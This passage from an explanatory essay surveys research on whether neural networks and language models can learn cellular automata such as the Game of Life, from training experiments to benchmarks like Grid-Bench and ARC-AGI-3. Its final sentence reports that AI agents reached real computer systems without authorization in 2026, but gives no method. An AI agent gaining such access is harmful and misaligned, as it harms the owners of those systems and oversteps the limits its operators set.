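|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
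| dead | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | live |
| dead | 4 | 1 | 2 | −8 | dead |
| live | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| live | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | live |
| live | 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | live |
| live | 4 | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | dead |

The remaining cases work too, so a network with 25 weights can compute one step of Life. Stacking n copies of the network computes n steps.

Springer and Kenyon then trained 64 networks of exactly this design. Each network started with random weights and trained on a million random boards, each paired with its correct next step. They counted a network as successful only if it became perfect, and three of the 64 did (about 4.7%).

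Wider networks did better. For one step, more than half of the networks succeeded once they had at least three times as many filters (sets of weights that scan the grid) as they needed. For two steps, it took four times as many. For three, four or five steps, fewer than half succeeded even with 24 times as many, the largest size tested. No network of the minimum size learned two or more steps.

They explain this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a big network learns because some small part of it started with lucky weights. The minimal design uses two filters in its first layer and one in its second. A network three times as wide has six filters in its first layer and three in its second. There are 15 ways to choose two filters from the six and 3 ways to choose one from the three, so the wider network contains 15 × 3 = 45 overlapping copies of the minimal design, and only one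 of them has to start with lucky weights.

The minimal networks were also fragile. Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to success, flipped the sign of one weight chosen at random, and trained again. About 20% of these networks failed. When they flipped one sign in a perfect network and trained it further, about 90% failed to recover, even though flipping that sign back would have restored the perfect network.

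### Was the task hard, or the training?

Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, attribute the difficulty to the activation function rather than to neural networks in general, as the title of the 2020 paper suggests. An activation function is a simple curve that a network applies to each number between its layers. Springer and Kenyon used the usual choice, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Ahmed and Davis tried nine alternatives in networks of the same minimal shape.

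The best activation function was a quadratic, *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*², with three coefficients learned during training. Networks using it learned Life in 128 of 128 runs, with either 34 or 29 adjustable numbers depending on which parts were frozen. That is slightly more than the original 25, but size can't explain the success, because a variant of ReLU with a learned slope for negative numbers also succeeded in 128 of 128 runs with only 23. Two fixed curves, one of them plain squaring, succeeded in 94% of runs with the original 25, while ReLU succeeded in none of its 16 runs.

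A quadratic suits Life because a single parabola can represent the rule. A cell's next state depends only on *x*, which is twice its number of live neighbors, plus 1 if the cell itself is live. The cell will be live at the next step exactly when *x* is 5, 6 or 7. The expression 2 − (*x* − 6)² is positive for those three totals and negative for all others. A ReLU can't rise and then fall again, so the network has to combine two that offset each other, as A and B do above.

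Ahmed and Davis recommend matching the curve to the problem, so the quadratic arguably supplies part of the answer, and nobody knows which curve matches English. But the network still had to find the right numbers, and the ReLU variant wasn't designed for Life.

The training data also matters. In the 2020 experiments, boards with 35% of their cells live raised the success rate of minimal networks to 14%. In *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*, Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) designed a single training board by hand. They filled a quarter of it with informative small patterns and reflected that quarter horizontally and vertically, so the network saw each pattern in several orientations. They compared training on this board with training on an endless supply of random boards, using ten training algorithms and 100 runs of each.

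The designed board helped only a little for one step, and gave worse results with a few algorithms, but it helped a lot for two steps. With Adam, the algorithm Springer and Kenyon had used, and an S-shaped activation function called tanh, the success rate rose from 15% on random boards to 68% on the designed board. For a version that had to use the same weights for both steps, it rose from 44% to 81%. Building in the fact that both steps follow the same rule therefore nearly tripled the success rate even on random boards. None of the networks tested learned three steps.

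Here are the results for one step with networks of about the minimum size:

| Experiment | Activation function | Training boards | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | random, any share live | 4.7% |
| Springer and Kenyon | ReLU | random, 35% live | 14% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | ReLU | random, 38% live | 24% |
| Bibin and Dereventsov | tanh, then ReLU | random, 38% live | 89% |
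| Bibin and Dereventsov | tanh, then ReLU | one designed board | 96% |
| Ahmed and Davis | ReLU | random, 50% live | 0% |
| Ahmed and Davis | tanh | random, 50% live | 0% |
| Ahmed and Davis | quadratic | random, 50% live | 100% |

The two tanh results on random boards, 89% and 0%, came from different training setups. Bibin and Dereventsov used tanh in only one layer, trained for longer, and searched for the best learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights). Ahmed and Davis used one learning rate throughout. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what small networks can learn.

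For one step of Life, the difficulty clearly lay in the training setup. For three or more steps, the cause is less clear, because Ahmed and Davis tested only one step. But an easy way around the problem is to train a network on one step and then run it three times. The networks that failed had to learn to compute the intermediate boards without being shown them.

### A task that no rule can do

Sometimes training can't succeed because no suitable setting exists. The best-known example for automata is the density classification task. The cells form a ring of 0s and 1s. If most of them are 1s at the start, the rule has to turn the whole ring to 1s, and otherwise to 0s. A program that can count does this easily, but each cell's next state depends only on its neighborhood. If each cell takes the majority value among itself and its two neighbors, the ring 111110000 never changes, although it has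 more 1s than 0s.

In 1995 Mark Land and Richard Belew proved that no two-state rule does the task perfectly. A short argument shows why. Suppose a perfect rule exists. It has to turn the repeating row 001001001… into all 0s after some number of steps, because only a third of the cells are 1s. It also has to leave a row of all 1s alone. Now make a ring from 600 cells of the repeating pattern and 300 cells of solid 1s. This ring has 200 + 300 = 500 1s out of 900, so the right answer is all 1s. But the cells far from the joins can't tell that they are in a mixed ring. After the same number of steps, the patterned part has turned to 0s and the solid part is still 1s, apart from some disturbance near the joins. The ring now has about 600 0s and 300 1s, and a perfect rule has to turn such a ring into all 0s. It therefore gets the original ring wrong. (If the disturbance is too wide, a longer ring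 with the same proportions will do.)

A rule can still be right most of the time. In the 1990s Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and colleagues looked for good rules with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of random rules, keeps the best, and mixes and mutates them. Some of the rules it found expand any sufficiently long block of one state until it fills the ring. This crude method often works, because the majority state is more likely to have such a block, but it becomes less accurate on longer rings. Other rules used a cleverer method, in which boundaries between regions travel along the ring like gliders and determine the answer when they collide.

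All these rules are lookup tables of the same size, and "it only applies a local rule" is equally true of each. We can't tell from that description which strategy a rule uses, how often it is right, or on which rings it fails. To find out, we have to test each rule, just as we have to test two language models with the same architecture and different weights.

### Transformers that learn Life

Convolutional networks have an advantage in learning Life because the assumption that only nearby cells matter is built into their design. Transformers don't have this advantage. *LifeGPT* gave a 12-layer transformer each 32 by 32 board as a single string of 1,024 digits. The cell directly above a given cell is 32 places earlier in the string, and the network had to learn this from examples, along with the fact that the board's edges wrap around.

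The model trained on 10,000 boards, each paired with its next step. After about 20 passes through them, it got at least 99.9% of cells right on ten test boards, and in most checks it got all of them right. At 99.9% accuracy, about one cell per board is wrong. When the researchers fed the model's own predictions back into it, three of the ten test patterns eventually went wrong, including the glider. In the R-pentomino's run, the model got one cell wrong by the fifth board, and the error spread. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors describes this case quite well, because Life has no way of repairing a wrong cell. The researchers concluded that the model learned a very good approximation of Life's rule rather than the rule itself.

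The choice of training boards also made a big difference. An earlier version trained only on boards with about half their cells live, and its accuracy dropped below 80% in places on boards with 10% to 30% live. The paper suggests that births were hard to learn. Another likely reason is that the model had rarely seen cells with fewer than two live neighbors, which make up only about 3.5% of cells on a half-live random board but about half on a board with 20% live. The version trained on boards of every density had almost none of this problem, but it also used a different masking method during training, so the boards may not explain all of the improvement.

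### Learning rules from examples

LifeGPT learned one rule. A harder test is to show a network a few steps of an unfamiliar automaton and ask it to continue. In the 2021 paper *Generalization over different cellular automata rules*, a convolutional network scored over 90% on new starting patterns but only a little over 70% on rules it hadn't trained on.

Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, tried this with a four-layer transformer. In his automata a cell's next state depends on five cells, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. Each of his 950,000 training examples had its own random rule. The model was given ten steps of a row of 20 cells and had to predict the next step. Ten steps should be enough to infer the rule, since he estimates that all 32 of its entries usually turn up within about six and a half. The model got 96% of cells right. None of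 the test rules appeared in training, so it must have learned something general about how to infer a rule and apply it.

Built-in assumptions can matter more than size. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer scored 100 on a single known rule but 25.8 on new worlds. Adding layers didn't reliably raise the score on new worlds. Models with four, six and eight layers scored 85.6, 37.3 and 52.7. Adding a small component tied to the 3 by 3 neighborhood in the latest frame raised the two-layer model's score on new worlds from 25.8 to 99.9, while increasing its size from 166,000 weights to 167,000.

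### Looking several steps ahead

Burtsev's model was much worse at skipping steps. He tried four kinds of training:

| What the model trained to do | Accuracy when skipping one step | Skipping two or three |
|---|---|---|
| Predict one later row | 80% | below 75% |
| Predict the next four rows together | 95% | about 75% |
| Predict a later row and the rule | 91% | about 85% |
| Predict a later row, with the rule supplied | nearly 100% | about 75% |

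The model in the last row of the table had the rule in its input, so it didn't have to infer it, but it still couldn't apply the rule three or four times in one go. Burtsev then varied the depth of the network. Predicting one step ahead took two layers, two steps took four, three took seven and four took ten. A transformer does a fixed amount of work in sequence before it produces an answer, so a computation with more steps needs more layers. All four models did better when they produced one row at a time and used each row as input for the next.

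The claim that such a model "can't look four steps ahead" may therefore be true of a single pass but false when the model writes down its intermediate results.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make a much longer jump, from a random row of 64 cells straight to the row 48 steps later, under three rules.

- Under Rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's state. After 48 steps, the flips have cancelled out and the row has simply moved 48 places to the right. The models learned this quickly.
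- Under Rule 30, which produces random-looking patterns, the models made no progress at all.
- Under Rule 54, a class 4 rule with gliders, they improved slowly and kept improving as they got more computing power.

Each of these rules is a table with eight entries, and all three programs do the same amount of work, but their outputs differ in how much structure a predictor with limited computing power can find in them. Finzi and colleagues call this epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure a model absorbs from its data. Rule 54 has a lot of it. Rule 15 has little because there is little to learn, and so does Rule 30, because almost all of its output looks like noise to the model.

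Transformers failed to predict Rule 30 when the jump was 48 steps, but one learned to predict it about as well as possible when the jump was eight. Finzi and colleagues also wrote out an explicit program for the rule that a transformer could follow. It is hard to say whether the models that failed at 48 steps in one pass had too few layers to express the answer or had enough and failed to learn it.

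Finzi and colleagues also compared two models that predicted Rule 54, one that went straight to the final row and one that worked through the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct model did better. Above a certain threshold, the step-by-step model suddenly overtook it, and the amount of structure it had to store dropped sharply. They think it had found the simple solution of applying the rule over and over. The direct model couldn't do enough computation for that, so it presumably learned shortcuts about gliders and their collisions. That explanation is plausible but still a guess, since their measurements show only how much the model learned, not what it learned.

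### Learning more than the rule

A model trained to imitate a simple process can end up more complex than the process. Finzi and colleagues tested this by running Rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, removing the first few cells of the starting row, and training a model to predict the result. A trivial program can produce this data, but predicting it is much harder because the model has to work out the missing cells from the part of the result it has already seen. With *h* cells missing there are 2^*h* possibilities, and the computing power needed for training grew exponentially with *h*. The models did learn the task when *h* was small, and they absorbed more structure than when no cells were missing.

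Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on the same point. A mystery writer can pick the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name on the last page has to reason from the clues. This example answers one version of the "nothing but" claim, that a text predictor can't contain anything that wasn't needed to write the text.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, tested whether such learning carries over to other tasks. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each on the output of a single elementary rule. They then froze each model's inner layers and trained only its input and output layers on a new task, either solving puzzles about shapes that move, turn and change color, or predicting the next move in games between strong chess players.

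The models trained on rules with more complicated behavior generally did better. They needed less training to reach 80% on the puzzles, and models trained on class 4 rules did best at chess. Models trained on rules that settle down or repeat did worse on average, and so did some trained on chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" between order and chaos, and conjecture that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

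The experiment doesn't come close to supporting that conjecture. Completing patterns of shapes and guessing chess moves are narrow tasks, and the chess models still needed real chess games to train their outer layers. Zhang and colleagues say that some chaotic rules produced worse models because those rules may be too random to predict, but this explanation is also doubtful. Under Rule 150, a cell becomes 1 exactly when an odd number of the three cells above it are 1s. The rule looks chaotic, but like Rule 90, it is one of the easiest to calculate far ahead. Perhaps these models did badly because there was too little to learn.

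The way the models solved their original task is more convincing evidence. To predict the next row, a model needs only the current row and the eight entries in the rule's table. Yet models trained on complicated rules also attended to earlier rows, and did so more as the rules got more complicated (a correlation of 0.66). Zhang and colleagues had expected one-step prediction to be too easy to teach the models anything, and had also trained models to predict five steps ahead, but the one-step models did better on the new tasks. Training seems to have produced a more elaborate solution than the task required, although a model can attend to earlier rows without getting much from them.

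So training can miss a solution that the network could express, or find one that nobody had in mind.

### Wolfram's trade-off

In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), Wolfram argues that the more fully a system uses its ability to compute, the harder it is to train. Learning depends on finding regularities, and a computationally irreducible process, which has no shortcut, offers few of them. On this view, an easily trained system can't be doing very deep computation.

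Several of these results fit the claim. Models learned to jump 48 steps ahead on Rule 15, which has a shortcut, but learned nothing on Rule 30, which has no known shortcut. Results for Rule 54 were in between. Burtsev's models also became less accurate when they had to skip steps, and Springer and Kenyon's networks learned one or two steps much more reliably than three or more.

Wolfram's claim concerns what a trained system does in one go, and the result on the Game of Life doesn't contradict it. Life is universal, but a network with 29 adjustable numbers learned to compute only a single step of it, which takes very little computation. It succeeded every time. No experiment here has produced a network that predicts a much later state of an irreducible process in one go.

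The claim is weaker as a statement about what trained systems can do overall. A small network that has learned one step of Life perfectly can run in a loop and, given a big enough grid and enough time, carry out any computation that Life can, including Rendell's Turing machine. Training only has to find the single step, which is the easy part, because repeating it provides the computational power. The loop still has to run every step, as irreducibility would lead us to expect, and each step has to be almost perfectly reliable, as LifeGPT's glider showed.

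A system's computing power also doesn't determine by itself how trainable the system is. Every network in the one-step table was learning the same rule, yet success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the activation function, the boards and the learning rate. If the trade-off alone determined trainability, those rates should have been about the same. It seems best to treat Wolfram's claim as a good rule of thumb about shortcuts. It gives a reason to doubt that a network can get the result of a long calculation in one pass, but not that it can learn the steps.

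## What has been shown about particular language models?

Burtsev's small transformer needed ten layers to compute four steps of an automaton in one go, and it did better when it wrote out each row before starting the next. Theorems about the transformer architecture suggest that this difference isn't limited to small networks.

### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has the same number of layers however long its prompt is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all known results place the problems a transformer can solve in one pass inside a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve if each gate can count how many of its inputs are 1. The class includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers, but probably not long calculations in which each step depends on the one before.

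Predicting Rule 110 many steps ahead is one such calculation. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) notes that nobody knows an efficient general shortcut for it. Because of Neary and Woods's result about predicting the rule in parallel, few computer scientists expect a transformer to always be able to do it in one pass, though nobody has proved this impossible.

A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can do much more. Take the Turing machine described earlier that adds one to a binary number. Given 1011, a transformer could write:

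```
read 1, write 0, move left
read 1, write 0, move left
read 0, write 1, stop
```

Each line depends only on the previous line and one symbol from the tape, so a shallow network can produce it, and the growing text serves as the machine's memory. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) credits Pérez and colleagues with the fundamental proof, in 2021, that transformers are universal. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal adapted the proof to decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots, with some changes to the standard design. Such a network can imitate any Turing machine if it has enough precision and can write an unlimited number of steps.

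Letting a transformer write out a few steps doesn't help much. If the precision is fixed and the number of steps grows only logarithmically with input length, the survey places standard transformers in a smaller class than TC⁰. That class excludes the problem of deciding whether a long string has an odd number of 1s, which a two-state device can solve.

The proofs depend on the network's precision, which is the number of digits it keeps for each number it computes. One way for the network to find the Turing machine's head is to average all the head's moves so far, counting a move right as 1 and a move left as −1. After a million moves, one more changes the average by about a millionth, so the network needs about 20 binary digits to register the change. In a 2020 proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues, the network needs far more digits because it stores the machine's whole memory in the digits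 of its numbers, so a million symbols of memory take roughly a million digits.

Newer results need far fewer digits. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a fixed number of digits is enough if the context window (the stretch of text the network can see) is long enough to hold the computation's memory. The window doesn't have to grow with the number of steps. In the 2026 paper on low precision, the number of digits grows, but only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. For a trillion steps, that is a little over 5, multiplied by some constant.

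*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion because it makes different assumptions. If a single transformer has to handle inputs of any length, finite precision causes errors that prevent it from imitating some Turing machines. Infinite precision doesn't fully solve the problem, because each token's influence shrinks as the input gets longer. But the paper also proves that an agent, which combines finite-precision transformers with a separate memory, is universal.

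The claim that transformers are Turing-complete means little unless the speaker states the assumptions about precision, memory and number of steps. The proofs show only that some choice of weights would make a transformer Turing-complete under those assumptions, and nobody knows whether a commercial model has such weights.

### Gemini and the 2,027 rules

In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) set out to prove that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model people could already use, is computationally universal. No other work on a language model comes as close to Cook's proof about Rule 110.

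They used a Lag system, a relative of the tag systems in Cook's proof. The system has a string of symbols and a list of rules. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds the output of the rule for that pair to the end of the string, and deletes only the first symbol.

A Lag system can't move back and forth along its string as a Turing machine does along its tape, so it treats the string as a loop. In the following example, a capital letter marks the position of the Turing machine's head. At each step the system copies the first letter to the end. The copy is a capital if the second letter is a capital, and lower case otherwise.

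```
start     a b C d
step 1    b C d a     read a b, add a
step 2    C d a B     read b C, add B
step 3    d a B c     read C d, add c
step 4    a B c d     read d a, add d
```

After four steps the letters are back in their original order and the head has moved one place to the left. Moving it right is much harder, because the system never reads a letter together with the one on its left when it makes the copy. Schuurmans and colleagues solve this by sending one marker left around the loop repeatedly while a second marker moves one place per lap. On a string of 100 symbols, imitating a Turing machine's move to the left takes 200 steps, and imitating a move to the right takes 980,400.

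They then applied the method to a 15-state, two-symbol universal Turing machine that Neary and Woods had designed. The resulting Lag system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. Of these, 2,011 add one symbol to the string and 16 add two. Without those 16, the string could never get longer, and the system would be no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, the limited machine that Pratt used in his objection to Smith's proof.

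After some experimentation, Schuurmans and colleagues wrote a single prompt containing all the rules. They set Gemini to choose its most probable token every time and fixed its random seeds, so that the same input would always produce the same output. For each rule, they gave Gemini the prompt followed by the rule's two symbols, and its output was right in all 2,027 cases. Every step of every computation is one of these cases, so they could prove that a long computation would work without running it. The proof wouldn't cover a run in which Gemini gave a different answer to one of those requests.

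An outside program stores the string, sends Gemini only the rules and the next two symbols, adds the output to the end of the string, and moves forward one place. Normally, software adds each new token directly after the text the model has just processed. Schuurmans and colleagues treat their loop as a natural extension of this and describe the model as "unaided". That description is reasonable in that the loop doesn't make any decisions, but the loop holds all the memory, and without it Gemini could work only on strings short enough to fit in its window.

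### What universality shows about Gemini's other abilities

A program that predicts the next token in a text record of Rule 110 is already a counterexample to the claim that a token predictor can't compute. The Gemini result provides a counterexample that is a real language model, but it shows very little about what else Gemini can do.

A 4-gram model predicts each token by looking up the previous three in a table, which is close to what people mean by "fancy autocomplete". A corollary in the same paper shows that such a model is also universal if it has the same kind of loop and its table contains the rules, so universality doesn't distinguish Gemini from a lookup table.

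The check shows that Gemini can find the right entry in a list of 2,027 rules and copy its output without making a mistake, which some models might fail to do. Schuurmans and colleagues expect that almost all current models could pass with a suitable prompt, but they tested only one. The check doesn't show that Gemini can plan a journey or prove a theorem. The loop could run a program that does either, but someone would have to write the program first.

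Schuurmans and colleagues end with a conjecture they admit is extreme. They suggest that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer already, and that training only makes its inputs and outputs understandable to people. If they are right, universality is even weaker evidence of ability, because a model that produces only gibberish would also be universal.

### Applying rules without a loop

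A more informative test is to remove the loop and ask a model to carry out many steps in one answer. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a benchmark, in which models run tag systems.

In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells, a set of rules and a list of events, and asked for the final grid. The models could write up to 128,000 tokens, including their reasoning, but couldn't run code.

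There are eight types of event. In one type, a piece moves until it hits an obstacle. The type most like a cellular automaton selects the cells near some point, adds each one to its immediate neighbors, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 4. Here it acts on the middle three cells of a row:

```
before    1 2 0 3 0
after     1 3 1 3 0
```

The center cell becomes 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, which leaves a remainder of 1.

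An answer counted as correct only if every cell was right. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 192 for four of the models.

| Events | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 192 | 192 | 191 |
| 1 | 183 | 137 | 148 | 69 |
| 8 | 145 | 91 | 33 | 18 |
| 16 | 87 | 61 | 18 | 5 |
| 32 | 57 | 35 | 6 | 2 |
| 64 | 25 | 14 | 0 | 1 |

All four models predict tokens, yet after eight events GPT-5.6 Sol got eight times as many grids right as GPT-5.4 Mini. Claude 5 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5 scored similarly after one event but very differently after eight, so a short test can be a poor guide to results on a longer one.

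On lists of eight or more automaton-like events, GPT-5.6 Sol got 24 of 96 grids right, while four of the six models got three or fewer. After 16 events, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 49 of 64 problems in two dimensions but 17 of 64 in four, although the grids had the same number of cells.

Many of the wrong answers were close. When GPT-5.6 Sol made a mistake, it typically had four cells wrong after 16 events and 33 after 64. Even after 64 events, it got about 82% of cells right on average, compared with 51% for copying the starting grid. For Claude 5 Sonnet, 134 of the 192 answers after 64 events were missing or unusable, so it may sometimes have run out of space before finishing.

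These scores are for single answers without tools. A model that could run code might write a short simulator and get every grid right, which would be evidence of a different ability.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025), an older study, also asked language models to infer the rule. It presented one-row automata as a game called Handsup. In the hard version, which allows as many rules as Burtsev's automata, no model gave a completely correct answer more than 10% of the time. Those models are well out of date, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

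### Why long calculations go wrong

LeCun's formula for accumulating errors can be compared with the results of *Grid-Bench*. GPT-5.6 Sol got 95.3% of single events right. If every event carried the same risk and no mistake were repaired, it would get about 131 grids right after eight events (actual number 145), 89 after 16 (87), 41 after 32 (57) and 9 after 64 (25). The formula's prediction is about right for 16 events but too low for the longest lists. The formula is much less accurate for Claude 5 Sonnet, predicting 13 correct grids after eight events when the model got 91.

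One reason is that the risk varies by event. Some only set a single cell, which is easy. Two of the eight event types, recoloring a connected region and sliding tiles together, also account for all but one of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers after 64 events.

A model could fail at a long calculation because it doesn't understand the method or because it slips while applying it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tries to distinguish these causes by putting the method in the prompt. In one test, models had to list the first moves of a ten-disc Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle behind Reid and colleagues' ant maze. The prompt explained that they could choose the disc for each move by writing the move's number in binary and finding the last 1. For example, move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. The discs had shuffled labels so that models couldn't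 repeat a memorized solution. Accuracy on long lists declined as it would if the models made many small random errors, which suggests that they slipped rather than misunderstood the method.

*Grid-Bench* provides some evidence for the same explanation. For 20 of its 192 series of events, GPT-5.6 Sol got a shorter version wrong and a longer version right, which would be unlikely if the model lacked the method.

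But the slips aren't always independent. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors on repetitive tasks build up faster than the number of steps, so accuracy suddenly collapses at a certain length. The cause is still unknown. One possibility is that models make more mistakes when the text in front of them already contains their own mistakes, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports. Larger models had this problem too, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

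The same paper points out that small improvements in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

### A million moves without a mistake

Software around a model can also catch its errors. One approach is to give the model very small tasks. *LOGOS-CA* (2026) runs automata whose rules are written in ordinary language. It calls a language model separately for every cell at every step, and the most expensive experiment cost $91.

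*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes the same approach to Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, which needs 1,048,575 moves. The system gives each move to a separate agent, discards answers that look unreliable, and collects votes until one answer leads by a set number. It completed the puzzle without an error.

A simple calculation shows why voting works so well. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, the votes are independent, and all the wrong votes agree with one another. The chance that the wrong answer gets four votes ahead first is then

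1 / (1 + 99⁴)

or about one in 96 million. The whole run would have about a 99% chance of being perfect. Without voting, the chance of getting through even the first 1,000 moves would be about 0.004%.

This is good evidence that a language model can complete some long tasks despite its errors. But the system depended on people who knew how to divide the puzzle into moves. Many real tasks have no known list of steps, and voting doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

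### Games without instructions

Grids and discs come with their rules. In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, a model plays turn-based games without instructions and has to discover what its actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

(human actions / model's actions)²

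with a maximum of 1. The human number comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that takes 100 actions where that player took ten therefore scores only 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% overall.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is also large when the setting is the same:

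| Effort setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An earlier OpenAI model showed a similar gap. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which kept the reasoning and summarized older text.

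Smith's critics asked whether his starting tape performed the computation, and a sceptic could ask the same about a harness. Sometimes the harness does account for most of a model's score. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the builders knew but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the 97.1% must have come from what the builders had put into the harness.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer but rejects any harness that contains knowledge about the test. This distinction seems right, because a record of earlier reasoning gives no hint about the rules of a new game, and human players remember their reasoning too. The 99.9% score is therefore reasonable evidence of what Astra can do with its usual memory. The 62.7% score is better for comparing it with other companies' models, which ran under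 the same conditions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, so the exact details need some caution.

ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played. Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the state, and used both to plan. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human in the tests. These findings are direct evidence that a model can build and use a compact description of an unfamiliar world, at least for games like these.

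The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, agrees that Astra looks impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Neither he nor ARC Prize thinks the score proves general intelligence.

Astra's results in other areas are uneven. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes software development tasks, it scored 57.9%, higher than the other models listed. Nobody could have derived either score from knowing that Astra predicts tokens, or from what people have built in the Game of Life.

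In March 2026, the language models that ARC Prize had tested scored below 1% on unfamiliar games. Those scores were good evidence about the models tested, but they didn't show that predicting the next token prevents a language model from learning such games. The model that solved nearly all the games six months later also predicted the next token.

In 2026, AI agents reached real computer systems without authorization. Those incidents are direct evidence that the agents involved could do more than produce harmless text, however someone describes the arithmetic inside them.
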